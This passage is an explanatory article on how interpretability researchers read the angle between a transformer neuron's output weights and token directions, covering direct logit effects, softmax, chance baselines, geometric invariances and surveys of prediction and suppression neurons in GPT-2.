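# What the angle between a neuron's output weights and a token direction shows in language models

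## Neurons, output weights and token directions

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 50,257 of them. The network contains tens of thousands of small units called neurons. When a neuron fires, it multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by how strongly it is firing and adds the result to the model's internal state. Each token also has a vector, which determines the token's score.

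The two vectors have the same number of entries, so anyone who has the model's weights can compute the angle between them without running the model on any text. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often use this angle to infer what a neuron does, partly because it takes so little computation. If a neuron's output weights point towards the vector for " coffee", they might call the neuron a booster of that word, and if the weights point away, a suppressor. Whether this inference is correct depends on details of how the model uses both vectors.

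### What a neuron adds

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. The model keeps a vector at every position, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector, which is now called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised this view of the transformer.

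The update from a feed-forward layer is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i \, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} + b$$

Here $x$ is a normalised copy of the residual stream, $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ is the output weight vector of neuron $i$, and $b$ is a constant. Only the activations $a_i$ depend on the text, so a neuron can add or subtract multiples of its output weight vector but can't add a vector in any other direction.

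An ordinary neuron has one vector of input weights, and its activation is

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b_{\text{in}})$$

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, or GELU, a smoothed version. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, large negative inputs come out close to zero, and negative inputs nearer zero give slightly negative outputs, never lower than about −0.17. So when an ordinary neuron activates strongly, its activation is always positive.

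Gated neurons work differently, and they are the usual design in more recent models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve such models, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Each neuron has three weight vectors: gate weights, linear input weights and output weights. In the SwiGLU version its activation is

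$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU, and GeGLU, the version in Gemma, uses GELU instead. Unlike these functions, the linear term that multiplies them has no lower bound. With Swish and a gate term of 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the linear term is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. The same neuron can therefore add its output weights on one input and subtract them just as strongly on another.

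Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the sign of every entry in both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. They use this symmetry to simplify their classification of neurons. It also means that for every gated neuron whose output weights point away from a token direction, there is another that behaves identically on every text but whose output weights point towards it, so the sign of the cosine alone doesn't show what a gated neuron does.

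### From the final state to a probability

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. (It also rescales each entry by a learned factor, which one can multiply into the next matrix.) The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's row is its token direction, and the dot product of that row with the normalised vector is the token's logit, or raw score.

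Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A token's probability depends on every other token's logit as well as its own.

### Length and angle

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, a token direction were $t = (3, 4)$, and a neuron's output weights were $w = (2, 0)$. Their dot product is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 0 = 6$. The norm of a vector is its length by Pythagoras, which gives 5 for $t$ and 2 for $w$. The cosine of the angle between them is the dot product divided by both norms:

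$$\cos\theta = \frac{t \cdot w}{\|t\|\,\|w\|} = \frac{6}{5 \times 2} = 0.6$$

A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Output weights of $(-2, 0)$ have a cosine of −0.6 with the same token direction, and output weights of $(4, -3)$ are at a right angle to it, so their cosine is zero. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the output weights, although the logits do. Making the original weights ten times longer, $w = (20, 0)$, raises the dot product from 6 to 60 but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

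In a space of 1,024 dimensions, unlike in a plane, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.03 away from zero. A cosine of 0.3 between a neuron's output weights and a token direction is therefore far larger than chance would produce, even though the angle is still 73 degrees and only 9% of the weight vector's squared length lies along the token direction.

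Researchers usually compare a neuron with the whole vocabulary at once. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the unembedding matrix by the neuron's output weights to get one number per token. It treats this list, called the neuron's vocabulary projection, as an approximation of the neuron's effect on the logits. For the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, this gives nearly five billion numbers from the weights alone. Labels such as "prediction neuron" and "suppression neuron" are based on how the numbers in a neuron's list are distributed.

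A language model takes the dot product of its final state with each token direction when it predicts a token. Concept directions are not part of this calculation, so an angle with one compares a neuron's output weights with a researcher's estimate. To estimate a direction for toxicity, a researcher typically collects toxic and harmless texts, records the residual stream at some layer for each, and fits a linear probe, a vector whose dot product with the state separates the two groups. Different texts or a different layer would give a somewhat different vector. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, warns in a tutorial that probes need labels fixed in advance and that their results may not reflect how the model does its original task.

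### How the practice arose

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which takes the residual stream partway through GPT-2 and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final state. The results mostly made sense, though nothing guarantees this, since the model only decodes its last layer. In the early layers the decoded tokens were nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and by the middle layers the model's final answer was often among the top candidates. One explanation is that each layer only adds to the vector, so a given direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer.

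That explanation holds better in some models and layers than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on two other models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and argued that even where it appears to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. The same problem affects any comparison of an early-layer neuron's output weights with token directions.

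Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) moved from states to individual neurons in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They proposed that a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and that its output weights act as a value that stores a distribution over the tokens likely to follow. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia text. To study the keys, they sampled 160 neurons, found the 25 text prefixes that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as prefixes about television shows or prefixes ending in "substitutes".

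For the values, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights by the output embedding matrix and checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. It almost never was in the first ten layers, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. This is strong evidence that the projections carry information in the upper layers, although the top token did not match for more than 96% of neurons. Requiring an exact match on one example is a harsh test, however. The researchers wrote that the method "naïvely" assumes all layers share one embedding space. They also noted that a neuron's activation does not change its ranking of tokens, which was true for their model because it used ReLU, so activations were never negative.

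*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) presented the version of the claim that most people now have in mind. It splits a neuron's influence on a token into a static score, the dot product of the output weights and the token direction, and a dynamic coefficient, the activation. Annotators looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each sampled neuron and marked any pattern shared by at least four of them. The top tokens for one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

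The 2022 study also tested whether neurons affect the model's text, which a readable list of tokens cannot show. The researchers picked ten neurons whose top tokens looked safe or polite ("thank", "respectful", "peaceful"), fixed their activations at 3, and had GPT-2 continue 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten neurons selected as harmless by an automatic toxicity grader reduced the share only to 52.7%. The first result is good evidence that output weights can do roughly what their top tokens suggest when added at high strength. It is weak evidence about what those neurons do when left alone, because the researchers chose the size and sign of the activations.

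In the paper's appendix, applying LayerNorm to the output weights before projecting them changed the token lists only moderately. The top 30 tokens with and without LayerNorm overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with almost no overlap for random vectors. The appendix also reports that in GPT-2, which uses GELU, some of the ten most influential neurons in a layer had negative activations. A negative activation reverses the scores, so a neuron that ranks "coffee" first lowers that token's logit.

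In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to all of the model's weights, including the input weights and attention matrices, ignoring LayerNorm and biases to simplify the algebra. They also averaged the embeddings of a few related tokens, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", to get a rough topic direction, which they used to find neurons for that topic. To check that the projections reflect what the model computes, they ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and compared the top tokens of each layer's most active weight vectors with the top tokens of that layer's state. The overlap was higher than with a randomly chosen state.

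Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then projected the change in each set of weights onto the vocabulary. The changes in the neurons' input weights often gave words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes in their output weights did not. Dar and colleagues called this curious, since output weights are what the layer adds to the residual stream. The result suggests that training can change a model's behaviour without the change in output weights projecting onto the relevant words. They also acknowledged that reading weights through the vocabulary does not rule out other factors.

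*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the basic picture of the feed-forward layer as a sum of value vectors weighted by activations.

### A neuron at −0.3

A hypothetical gated neuron is in a late layer of a model whose residual stream has 1,024 entries. Its output weights have a cosine of −0.3 with the token direction of " again". (The token includes the leading space; "again" without the space is a separate token with its own direction.) The angle is about 107 degrees, and the cosine is ten times the size expected by chance. Someone sorting the vocabulary by this neuron's projection would probably find " again" near the bottom of the list, and might well conclude that the neuron suppresses the word.

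The angle between a neuron's output weights and a token direction doesn't show whether the neuron's activation is positive or negative. Suppose a neuron's output weights point away from the direction for " again", but its activation is −4 whenever the text describes a second attempt, as in "She failed the exam, so she took it". The negative activation reverses the effect of the weights and moves the residual stream towards " again", so it would be misleading to say that the neuron suppresses the word based on the angle alone.

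## From an angle to a change in probability

Suppose the neuron whose output weights point away from " again" is in the model's last layer. Only the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and the softmax come after it, so one can calculate exactly how the angle affects the logit and how the logit affects the probability. The first calculation requires four numbers besides the cosine of the angle, and the second requires the logits of all the other tokens.

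### The direct effect on a logit

Write $x$ for the final residual stream and $s$ for the standard deviation of its entries, which is the number LayerNorm divides by. The neuron has added $a\,w$ to $x$, where $a$ is its activation and $w$ its output weights. If the entries of $w$ average zero, LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean doesn't affect them, and the neuron's contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

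$$\Delta z_t = \frac{a\,(w \cdot t)}{s} = \frac{a\,\|w\|\,\|t\|\cos\theta}{s}$$

This is the neuron's direct effect on the logit, meaning the difference between the token's actual logit and the logit it would have if the activation were zero and $s$ stayed the same. Llama and Gemma models use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. The formula is the same, with the root mean square as $s$.

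Suppose the " again" neuron's output weights have norm 2, the token direction has norm 1.5, and $s$ is 3. With a cosine of −0.3 and an activation of −4, the direct effect is $(-4)(2)(1.5)(-0.3)/3 = 1.2$. At the same angle, the direct effect is 0.12 for an activation of −0.4 and −1.2 for an activation of +4. If the residual stream were four times longer at that position, $s$ would be 12, and an activation of −4 at the same angle would raise the logit by only 0.3.

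Holding $s$ fixed is an approximation, because removing the neuron also changes the length of the residual stream. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small. They set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated this with LayerNorm's denominator frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but they did for a small group that acts mainly through the normalisation. For neurons in earlier layers, the formula also leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output.

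Stolfo and colleagues compared each neuron's activation with its average, whereas the formula above compares it with zero. If the " again" neuron has an average activation of −3, then at −4 it raises the logit by 1.2 compared with zero but by only 0.3 compared with its average. A neuron that always fires at about the same strength can therefore have a large direct effect compared with zero and almost none compared with its average.

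### Dot product or cosine

Suppose a last-layer neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with a token direction, output weights of norm 0.5 and an activation of 0.5. A second last-layer neuron has a cosine of only 0.15 with the same direction, but its norm is 3 and its activation is 4. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.15 for the first neuron and 1.8 for the second, so the second raises the token's logit twelve times as much, although its output weights are much closer to perpendicular to the token direction.

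Unlike the cosine, the dot product $w \cdot t$ depends on the norms of both vectors. Divided by $s$, it is the change in the logit per unit of activation, so it is the natural measure of which logits a neuron moves most. For a single neuron, ranking tokens by dot product differs from ranking them by cosine only because token directions have different norms.

Comparing different neurons by dot product is harder, because the norm of the output weights is partly arbitrary in some architectures. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights doubles its activation, so the neuron adds the same vector as before on every text. The model is unchanged, but the neuron's dot product with every token direction has halved. In a gated neuron, doubling only the linear input weights and halving the output weights has the same effect. This rescaling isn't exact for the neurons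 in GPT-2, because GELU doesn't double when its input doubles. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages very uneven splits between input and output weights but doesn't make norms comparable across neurons that fire at different strengths.

One remedy is to multiply the dot product by the typical size of the neuron's activation on real text. Rescaling the weights doesn't change this product, but the weights alone are no longer enough to compute it, because measuring activations requires running the model.

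The cosine doesn't change under this kind of rescaling and has a known distribution for random vectors, so it is the better measure of whether output weights point toward a particular token. Gurnee and colleagues plotted dot products to show what individual neurons do to the logits, and used cosines when they compared all the neurons in a model.

### Why a higher logit can mean a lower probability

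Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 2 and 0. At an activation of 1, a neuron directly adds 0.5 to A's logit and 1.5 to B's, and at −1 it subtracts the same amounts.

| Token | Logit change at activation 1 | Probability at activation 0 | Probability at activation 1 | Probability at activation −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 0.468 | 0.263 | 0.629 |
| B | +1.5 | 0.468 | 0.715 | 0.231 |
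| C | 0 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.140 |

At an activation of 1, A's logit rises from 2 to 2.5, but its probability falls by almost half because B's logit rises more. At −1, A's logit falls to 1.5, but its probability rises to 0.629. A's probability moves in the opposite direction to its logit at both activations, so it would be wrong to call the neuron a booster of A just because its output weights have a positive dot product with the direction for A.

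The general rule comes from the logarithm of the softmax, $\ln p_t = z_t - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For small changes in the logits, differentiating this gives

$$\Delta p_t \approx p_t\Big(\Delta z_t - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by each token's current probability. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average. In the example, the average is $0.468 \times 0.5 + 0.468 \times 1.5 = 0.937$ and A's logit rises by 0.5, so the predicted change in A's probability is $0.468 \times (0.5 - 0.937) = -0.204$. The true change is −0.205. The rule is less accurate at an activation of −1, where it predicts a gain of 0.204 and the true gain is 0.160. It's safer to recompute the softmax for changes this large.

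If a neuron changes every logit by the same amount, the bracket is zero and no probability changes. Stolfo and colleagues used this to search for neurons with little direct effect, by looking for those whose normalised scores barely vary across the vocabulary.

Because of the factor $p_t$ in front of the bracket, the effect of a logit change depends on the token's current probability, and it is largest when that probability is far from both 0 and 1. Raising one token's logit by 1, with the others unchanged, raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.73, but only from 0.01 to 0.027 or from 0.99 to 0.996.

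One can also write the rule in terms of vectors. Substituting the direct effect for each $\Delta z$ gives

$$\Delta p_t \approx p_t\,\frac{a}{s}\; w \cdot (t - \bar t\,), \qquad \bar t = \sum_j p_j\,t_j$$

Here $\bar t$ is the average of all the token directions, weighted by the tokens' probabilities at that point in the text. To first order, the relevant angle is between the output weights and $t - \bar t$, so it changes with the context. After "She failed the exam, so she took it", the most likely alternative to " again" might be " twice", while in another sentence it might be " home". If the neuron raises the logit of " again", raises that of " twice" more, and doesn't change that of " home", the same activation can lower the probability of " again" in the first sentence and raise it in the second.

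For a claim about a choice between two tokens, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is simpler to use. The ratio depends only on the two tokens' logits, so the change in $\ln(p_A/p_B)$ is exactly $a\,w \cdot (t_A - t_B)/s$ if the scale $s$ is treated as fixed. In the example, the change is −1 at an activation of 1, so A goes from being as likely as B to being 0.37 times as likely, whatever happens to C.

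### Cosines expected by chance

If $w$ points in a uniformly random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, its cosine with any fixed token direction averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. We can rotate the axes so that the token direction lies along the first one. The cosine is then the first entry of $w$ after rescaling $w$ to length 1. The squares of the rescaled vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages $1/d$.

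This standard deviation is the right comparison for a token that the researcher chose in advance. Usually, though, the researcher computes the whole vocabulary projection and then looks at the top tokens. Even for a random vector, the largest of tens of thousands of cosines will be more than four standard deviations above zero, and a researcher who searches every neuron in the model for the best match should expect a still larger value. The table gives approximate values for independent random directions.

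| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | 50,257 | 128,256 |
| Standard deviation of one cosine | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Largest cosine for one neuron | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Largest cosine for any neuron | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A top-token cosine of 0.12 would be unremarkable in GPT-2 small but well above chance in Llama-3.1-8B, so a fixed threshold such as 0.1 is stricter in some models than in others. The " again" neuron has a cosine of −0.3 in a space of 1,024 dimensions, which passes even the strictest of these tests.

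A readable top token isn't evidence of a small, targeted effect. With the norms, scale and activation size from the " again" example, a cosine of 1 would change the logit by 4. Output weights in a random direction would typically change each token's logit by about 0.12, and would raise the logit of the best-aligned token in the vocabulary by about 0.5.

Near-perpendicular random directions are so plentiful that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses random matrices with approximately perpendicular columns to show that a layer can hold exponentially many features. But trained weights are not random. Training shapes output weights and token directions together, and both may vary mainly within the same part of the space. If both lay within the same 100 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a typical cosine would be 0.1 instead of 0.036, even for neurons with no particular relation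 to the token.

Token directions also cluster. Those for " again", " Again" and "again" tend to be similar, so a vector that happens to be close to one will probably be close to the others, and its top tokens will look like a concept. This probably helps explain why even random vectors produced some recognisable concepts in the 2022 study by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues.

A better control therefore keeps the real token directions and replaces the neuron. One option is to compare the neuron's cosine with " again" to those of all the other neurons in its layer. If a fifth of them are just as far from zero, the angle isn't distinctive, even at ten standard deviations. Another option is to shuffle the entries of the neuron's output weights, which preserves their values and norm but destroys their direction. Shuffling is the weaker control when output weights and token directions are unusually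 large in the same few coordinates of the residual stream, because it also removes that shared pattern.

One can test a claim about many neurons, such as "neurons promote the words that tend to follow their triggers", by randomly matching each neuron's output weights with another neuron's triggers. Any agreement that remains comes from words that are common everywhere.

Randomly chosen real neurons are a useful comparison for effects as well as angles. Gurnee and colleagues compared one unusual neuron with 20 others drawn at random from the last two layers, after excluding neurons with very large norms or very uniform effects on the logits.

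### Choices that change the angle

The formula for the direct effect assumed that the entries of $w$ average zero. In a model with LayerNorm, we can always subtract the mean of $w$ from each entry without changing the model's output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input anyway. Gurnee and colleagues do this for every neuron before they compute any cosines. In a model with RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, the same step would change the model's output.

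They also subtract a vector shared by all the token directions. Adding the same vector to every token direction changes all the logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can greatly change the cosines. Suppose a model has two tokens with directions $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. A neuron with output weights $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.995 with both but doesn't affect their relative probabilities. A neuron with output weights $(0, 1)$ has cosines of only 0.0995 and −0.0995 but does affect their relative probabilities. After subtracting the mean direction, $(10, 0)$, the first neuron's dot product with both token directions is zero and the second's cosines are 1 and −1.

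The token embeddings of GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, share a large offset, so pairs of them have high cosines until one subtracts it. Most researchers subtract the plain average over the vocabulary, which gives each of the thousands of rare tokens as much weight as a common one. Subtracting a frequency-weighted average would also leave the predictions unchanged but would give somewhat different cosines.

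Researchers fold LayerNorm's learned factors, called gains, into a token direction by multiplying each entry by the corresponding gain. If the gains are 3 and 0.5, a token direction of $(1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 0.5)$. For a neuron with output weights $(0, 1)$, the cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.16. The cosine computed without the gains overstates the neuron's alignment, because the model shrinks the only coordinate the neuron contributes to.

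Rare tokens cause a different problem. At each training step, gradient descent moves the direction of the correct next token towards the current normalised state, and moves every other token's direction away from it in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. A token that is in the vocabulary but almost never in the training text is therefore almost always moved away. Many such tokens end up with similar directions and unusual norms, for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In GPT-2 large, some of these tokens appear near the top of the list for many unrelated neurons.

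Switching from dot products to cosines removes the advantage of tokens with long directions, but it gives tokens with very short directions as much weight as any other, although a neuron can hardly change their logits. Token frequency also still affects the angles. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) that cosines between BERT's vectors for words in context understate how similar people judge frequent words to be, and they traced this to how often the words occur in the training data. A practical correction for neurons is to compare each score with the scores the same token gets from all other neurons, so that a token that ranks near the top for every neuron no longer stands out.

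A model has an input embedding for each token as well as a direction in the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, but many other models learn two, and only the unembedding matrix enters the formula for the direct effect. In those models, a neuron's cosine with a token's input embedding shows how much its output resembles the vector the model starts from when it reads that token, not how much the neuron directly promotes predicting it. Gurnee and colleagues were concerned that sharing a matrix might have produced their GPT-2 findings, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have separate matrices, and got largely the same results.

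### Whether training fixes the angle

The gains can be folded into either the token direction or the neuron's output weights, and the choice can change the cosine. In the example with gains of 3 and 0.5, the dot product is 0.5 either way, but the cosine is 0.16 if the gains multiply the token direction and 0.71 if they multiply the output weights.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines this kind of freedom in recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. The model approximates a table of past choices $X$ by $XAB^\top$, where the rows of $XA$ are the user vectors and the rows of $B$ are the item vectors. Let $D$ be any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Replacing $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$ multiplies each coordinate of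 the user vectors by the matching diagonal entry of $D$ and divides the same coordinate of the item vectors by it. This can change the cosines between vectors without changing any of the predictions.

Whether this matters depends on how the model is trained. If training penalises the size of the product $AB^\top$, every choice of $D$ gives an equally good solution. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If training penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, which is similar to weight decay, the solution is unique up to rotation, and rotations preserve cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines measure similarity well. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, rescaling one trained model in different ways greatly changed which items appeared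 similar.

The proofs cover only linear models of this type. The paper predicts similar or worse problems in deep networks but does not demonstrate them.

A neuron's cosine with a token corresponds most closely to the cosine between a user and an item, because in both cases the model takes the dot product of the two vectors. Rescaling by $D$ changes the norms of the user and item vectors but not their dot product. Since norms are always positive, the cosine can change in size but not in sign. Cosines between two items, or between two token directions, can also change sign. The result therefore gives more reason to distrust the size of a neuron's cosine with a token, and any ranking based on it, than to distrust its sign.

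*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes a more general argument about the softmax. If $\lambda$ is the model's final vector for a context and $\gamma$ is a token's vector, one can replace every $\gamma$ by $M\gamma + \beta$ and every $\lambda$ by $M^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $M$ and constant vector $\beta$. This changes the dot product $\lambda \cdot \gamma$ by the same amount for every token, so the probabilities don't change. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it can't favour one version over another. Angles between token vectors, or between the differences of token vectors that represent concepts, can therefore be quite different in two versions that make identical predictions.

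Park and colleagues then proposed a principle for choosing a geometry. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which the directions of all such concepts are perpendicular. The authors add an assumption: for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. Given this, and enough separable concepts to span the space, they prove that any causal inner product must satisfy an equation involving the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The equation leaves $d$ numbers undetermined. They set all of these to 1, and say they have no principle for doing so, which gives

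$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

This is the same as stretching and squeezing the space until the token vectors vary equally in every direction (called whitening), then taking ordinary dot products.

The experiments tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For all but one, word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differed in roughly the same direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product. When the researchers added a male-to-female vector to the final state of contexts where the next word should be "king", the probability of "queen" rose relative to "king", but the probability of the capitalised "King" relative to "king" stayed about the same.

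The near-perpendicular concepts are the weakest of these results as evidence for the chosen geometry, because almost any two directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection to later work on categories and hierarchies of concepts. It reports that random vectors are perpendicular after whitening and that even untrained token vectors show the same geometry. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with "king" and "queen", which doesn't depend on concepts being nearly perpendicular.

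Park and colleagues say that they don't address model parameters or intermediate layers, so their theorems are not about neurons. Their argument is also consistent with the direct-effect formula, because a last-layer neuron contributes to the context vector, and the softmax uses the dot product of that vector with each token vector. The softmax probabilities determine these dot products except for a shift common to all tokens.

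There are also fewer ways to rewrite a transformer's parameters without changing its outputs than the softmax alone would allow. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that a quantity describes the parameters and not the model if it changes when one rewrites the parameters without changing the function the model computes. Rotation and uniform scaling of the space preserve cosines, but uneven stretching does not. In a transformer, stretching the residual stream in some directions more than others would change the standard deviation that each normalisation divides by, and so would usually change the outputs. A researcher can remove the remaining ambiguities. Folding the final gains into the unembedding matrix removes the freedom to move a factor from one to the other (available if the model has a separate input embedding), and subtracting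 the mean token direction cancels any vector added to every token direction.

By this test, the cosine between output weights and token directions describes the model, rather than just its parameters, only after folding and centring. For gated neurons, the sign of the cosine still fails the test because of the sign-flip symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze point out. If the cosine is multiplied by the activation, the sign of their product passes.

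Concept directions need more care than token directions because researchers obtain them in two ways that are not interchangeable. Yao and colleagues distinguish a displacement, which is added to a state, from a readout, whose dot product with a state gives a score. A neuron's output weights are a displacement, and token directions and the weights of a linear probe are readouts. The dot product of a displacement and a readout is the change in the score when the displacement is added. It stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, provided each vector is transformed in its own way.

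The average difference between a model's states on toxic and harmless texts is another displacement, although it is stored as a list of numbers like a probe. Its dot product with a neuron's output weights measures how similar two changes to the state are, which depends on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues note that the usual penalty on large probe weights also makes a probe's fitted direction depend on how the space is scaled. Two researchers could therefore get different cosines for the same neuron from the same texts if one fits a probe and the other subtracts averages.

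## What surveys of weights find

A vocabulary projection takes one matrix multiplication, so researchers can compute one for every neuron in a model and look for patterns. Gurnee and colleagues did this for five copies of GPT-2 medium, which a Stanford group had trained on the same data from different random seeds. Each copy has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, so the five copies have 491,520 neurons in total. Each neuron's projection is a list of 50,257 numbers. That is too many lists to read, so Gurnee and colleagues summarised each one by its variance, skew and kurtosis, three standard measures of a distribution's shape.

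### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Write $z_1, \dots, z_V$ for the numbers in a neuron's vocabulary projection and $\mu$ for their average. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the average of $(z_i - \mu)^2$, and the other two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i \Big(\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}\Big)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i \Big(\frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4$$

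Cubing a number keeps its sign, so the skew is positive when the most extreme values lie above the average and negative when they lie below it. The fourth power is never negative and grows very fast, so the kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, on either side. A bell curve of any width has a kurtosis of 3.

The table gives the three measures for four invented neurons in a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

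| Vocabulary projection | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 | None |
| 10 tokens at 1, 495 at 0.1, 495 at −0.1 | 0.02 | 3.4 | 24.8 | Prediction neuron |
| 10 tokens at −1, 495 at 0.1, 495 at −0.1 | 0.02 | −3.4 | 24.8 | Suppression neuron |
| 500 tokens at 0.5, 500 at −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | Partition neuron |

High kurtosis identifies neurons that strongly affect a few tokens, and the sign of the skew separates prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Partition neurons affect nearly every token, so they have low kurtosis and must be identified by their variance.

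GPT-2 medium has clear examples of all three types. When its activation is positive, one prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, most of which appear in text as years, and barely changes most other logits. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't, which affects whether the model starts a new word or continues the current one.

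The length of a neuron's output weights is partly arbitrary. Changing it multiplies the whole list by a positive number, which changes the variance but not the skew or kurtosis. To compare neurons across layers, Gurnee and colleagues computed all three measures from cosines, so the length doesn't affect the variance either.

None of these measures depends on what the tokens mean. Ten unrelated words at 1 would give the same kurtosis as ten tokens that are years. To check for meaning, Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automatic labels, such as "contains a digit" or "is all capitals", and calculated how much of the variance in a list each label accounts for. In the invented prediction neuron above, suppose the ten tokens at 1 are exactly those with the label "year". The variance is 0 among the years and 0.01 among the remaining tokens. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.0099,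 half the original 0.0198, so the label accounts for half of the variance. This procedure only finds patterns that someone has written a label for. The researchers also inspected many neurons by hand.

### Where these neurons lie

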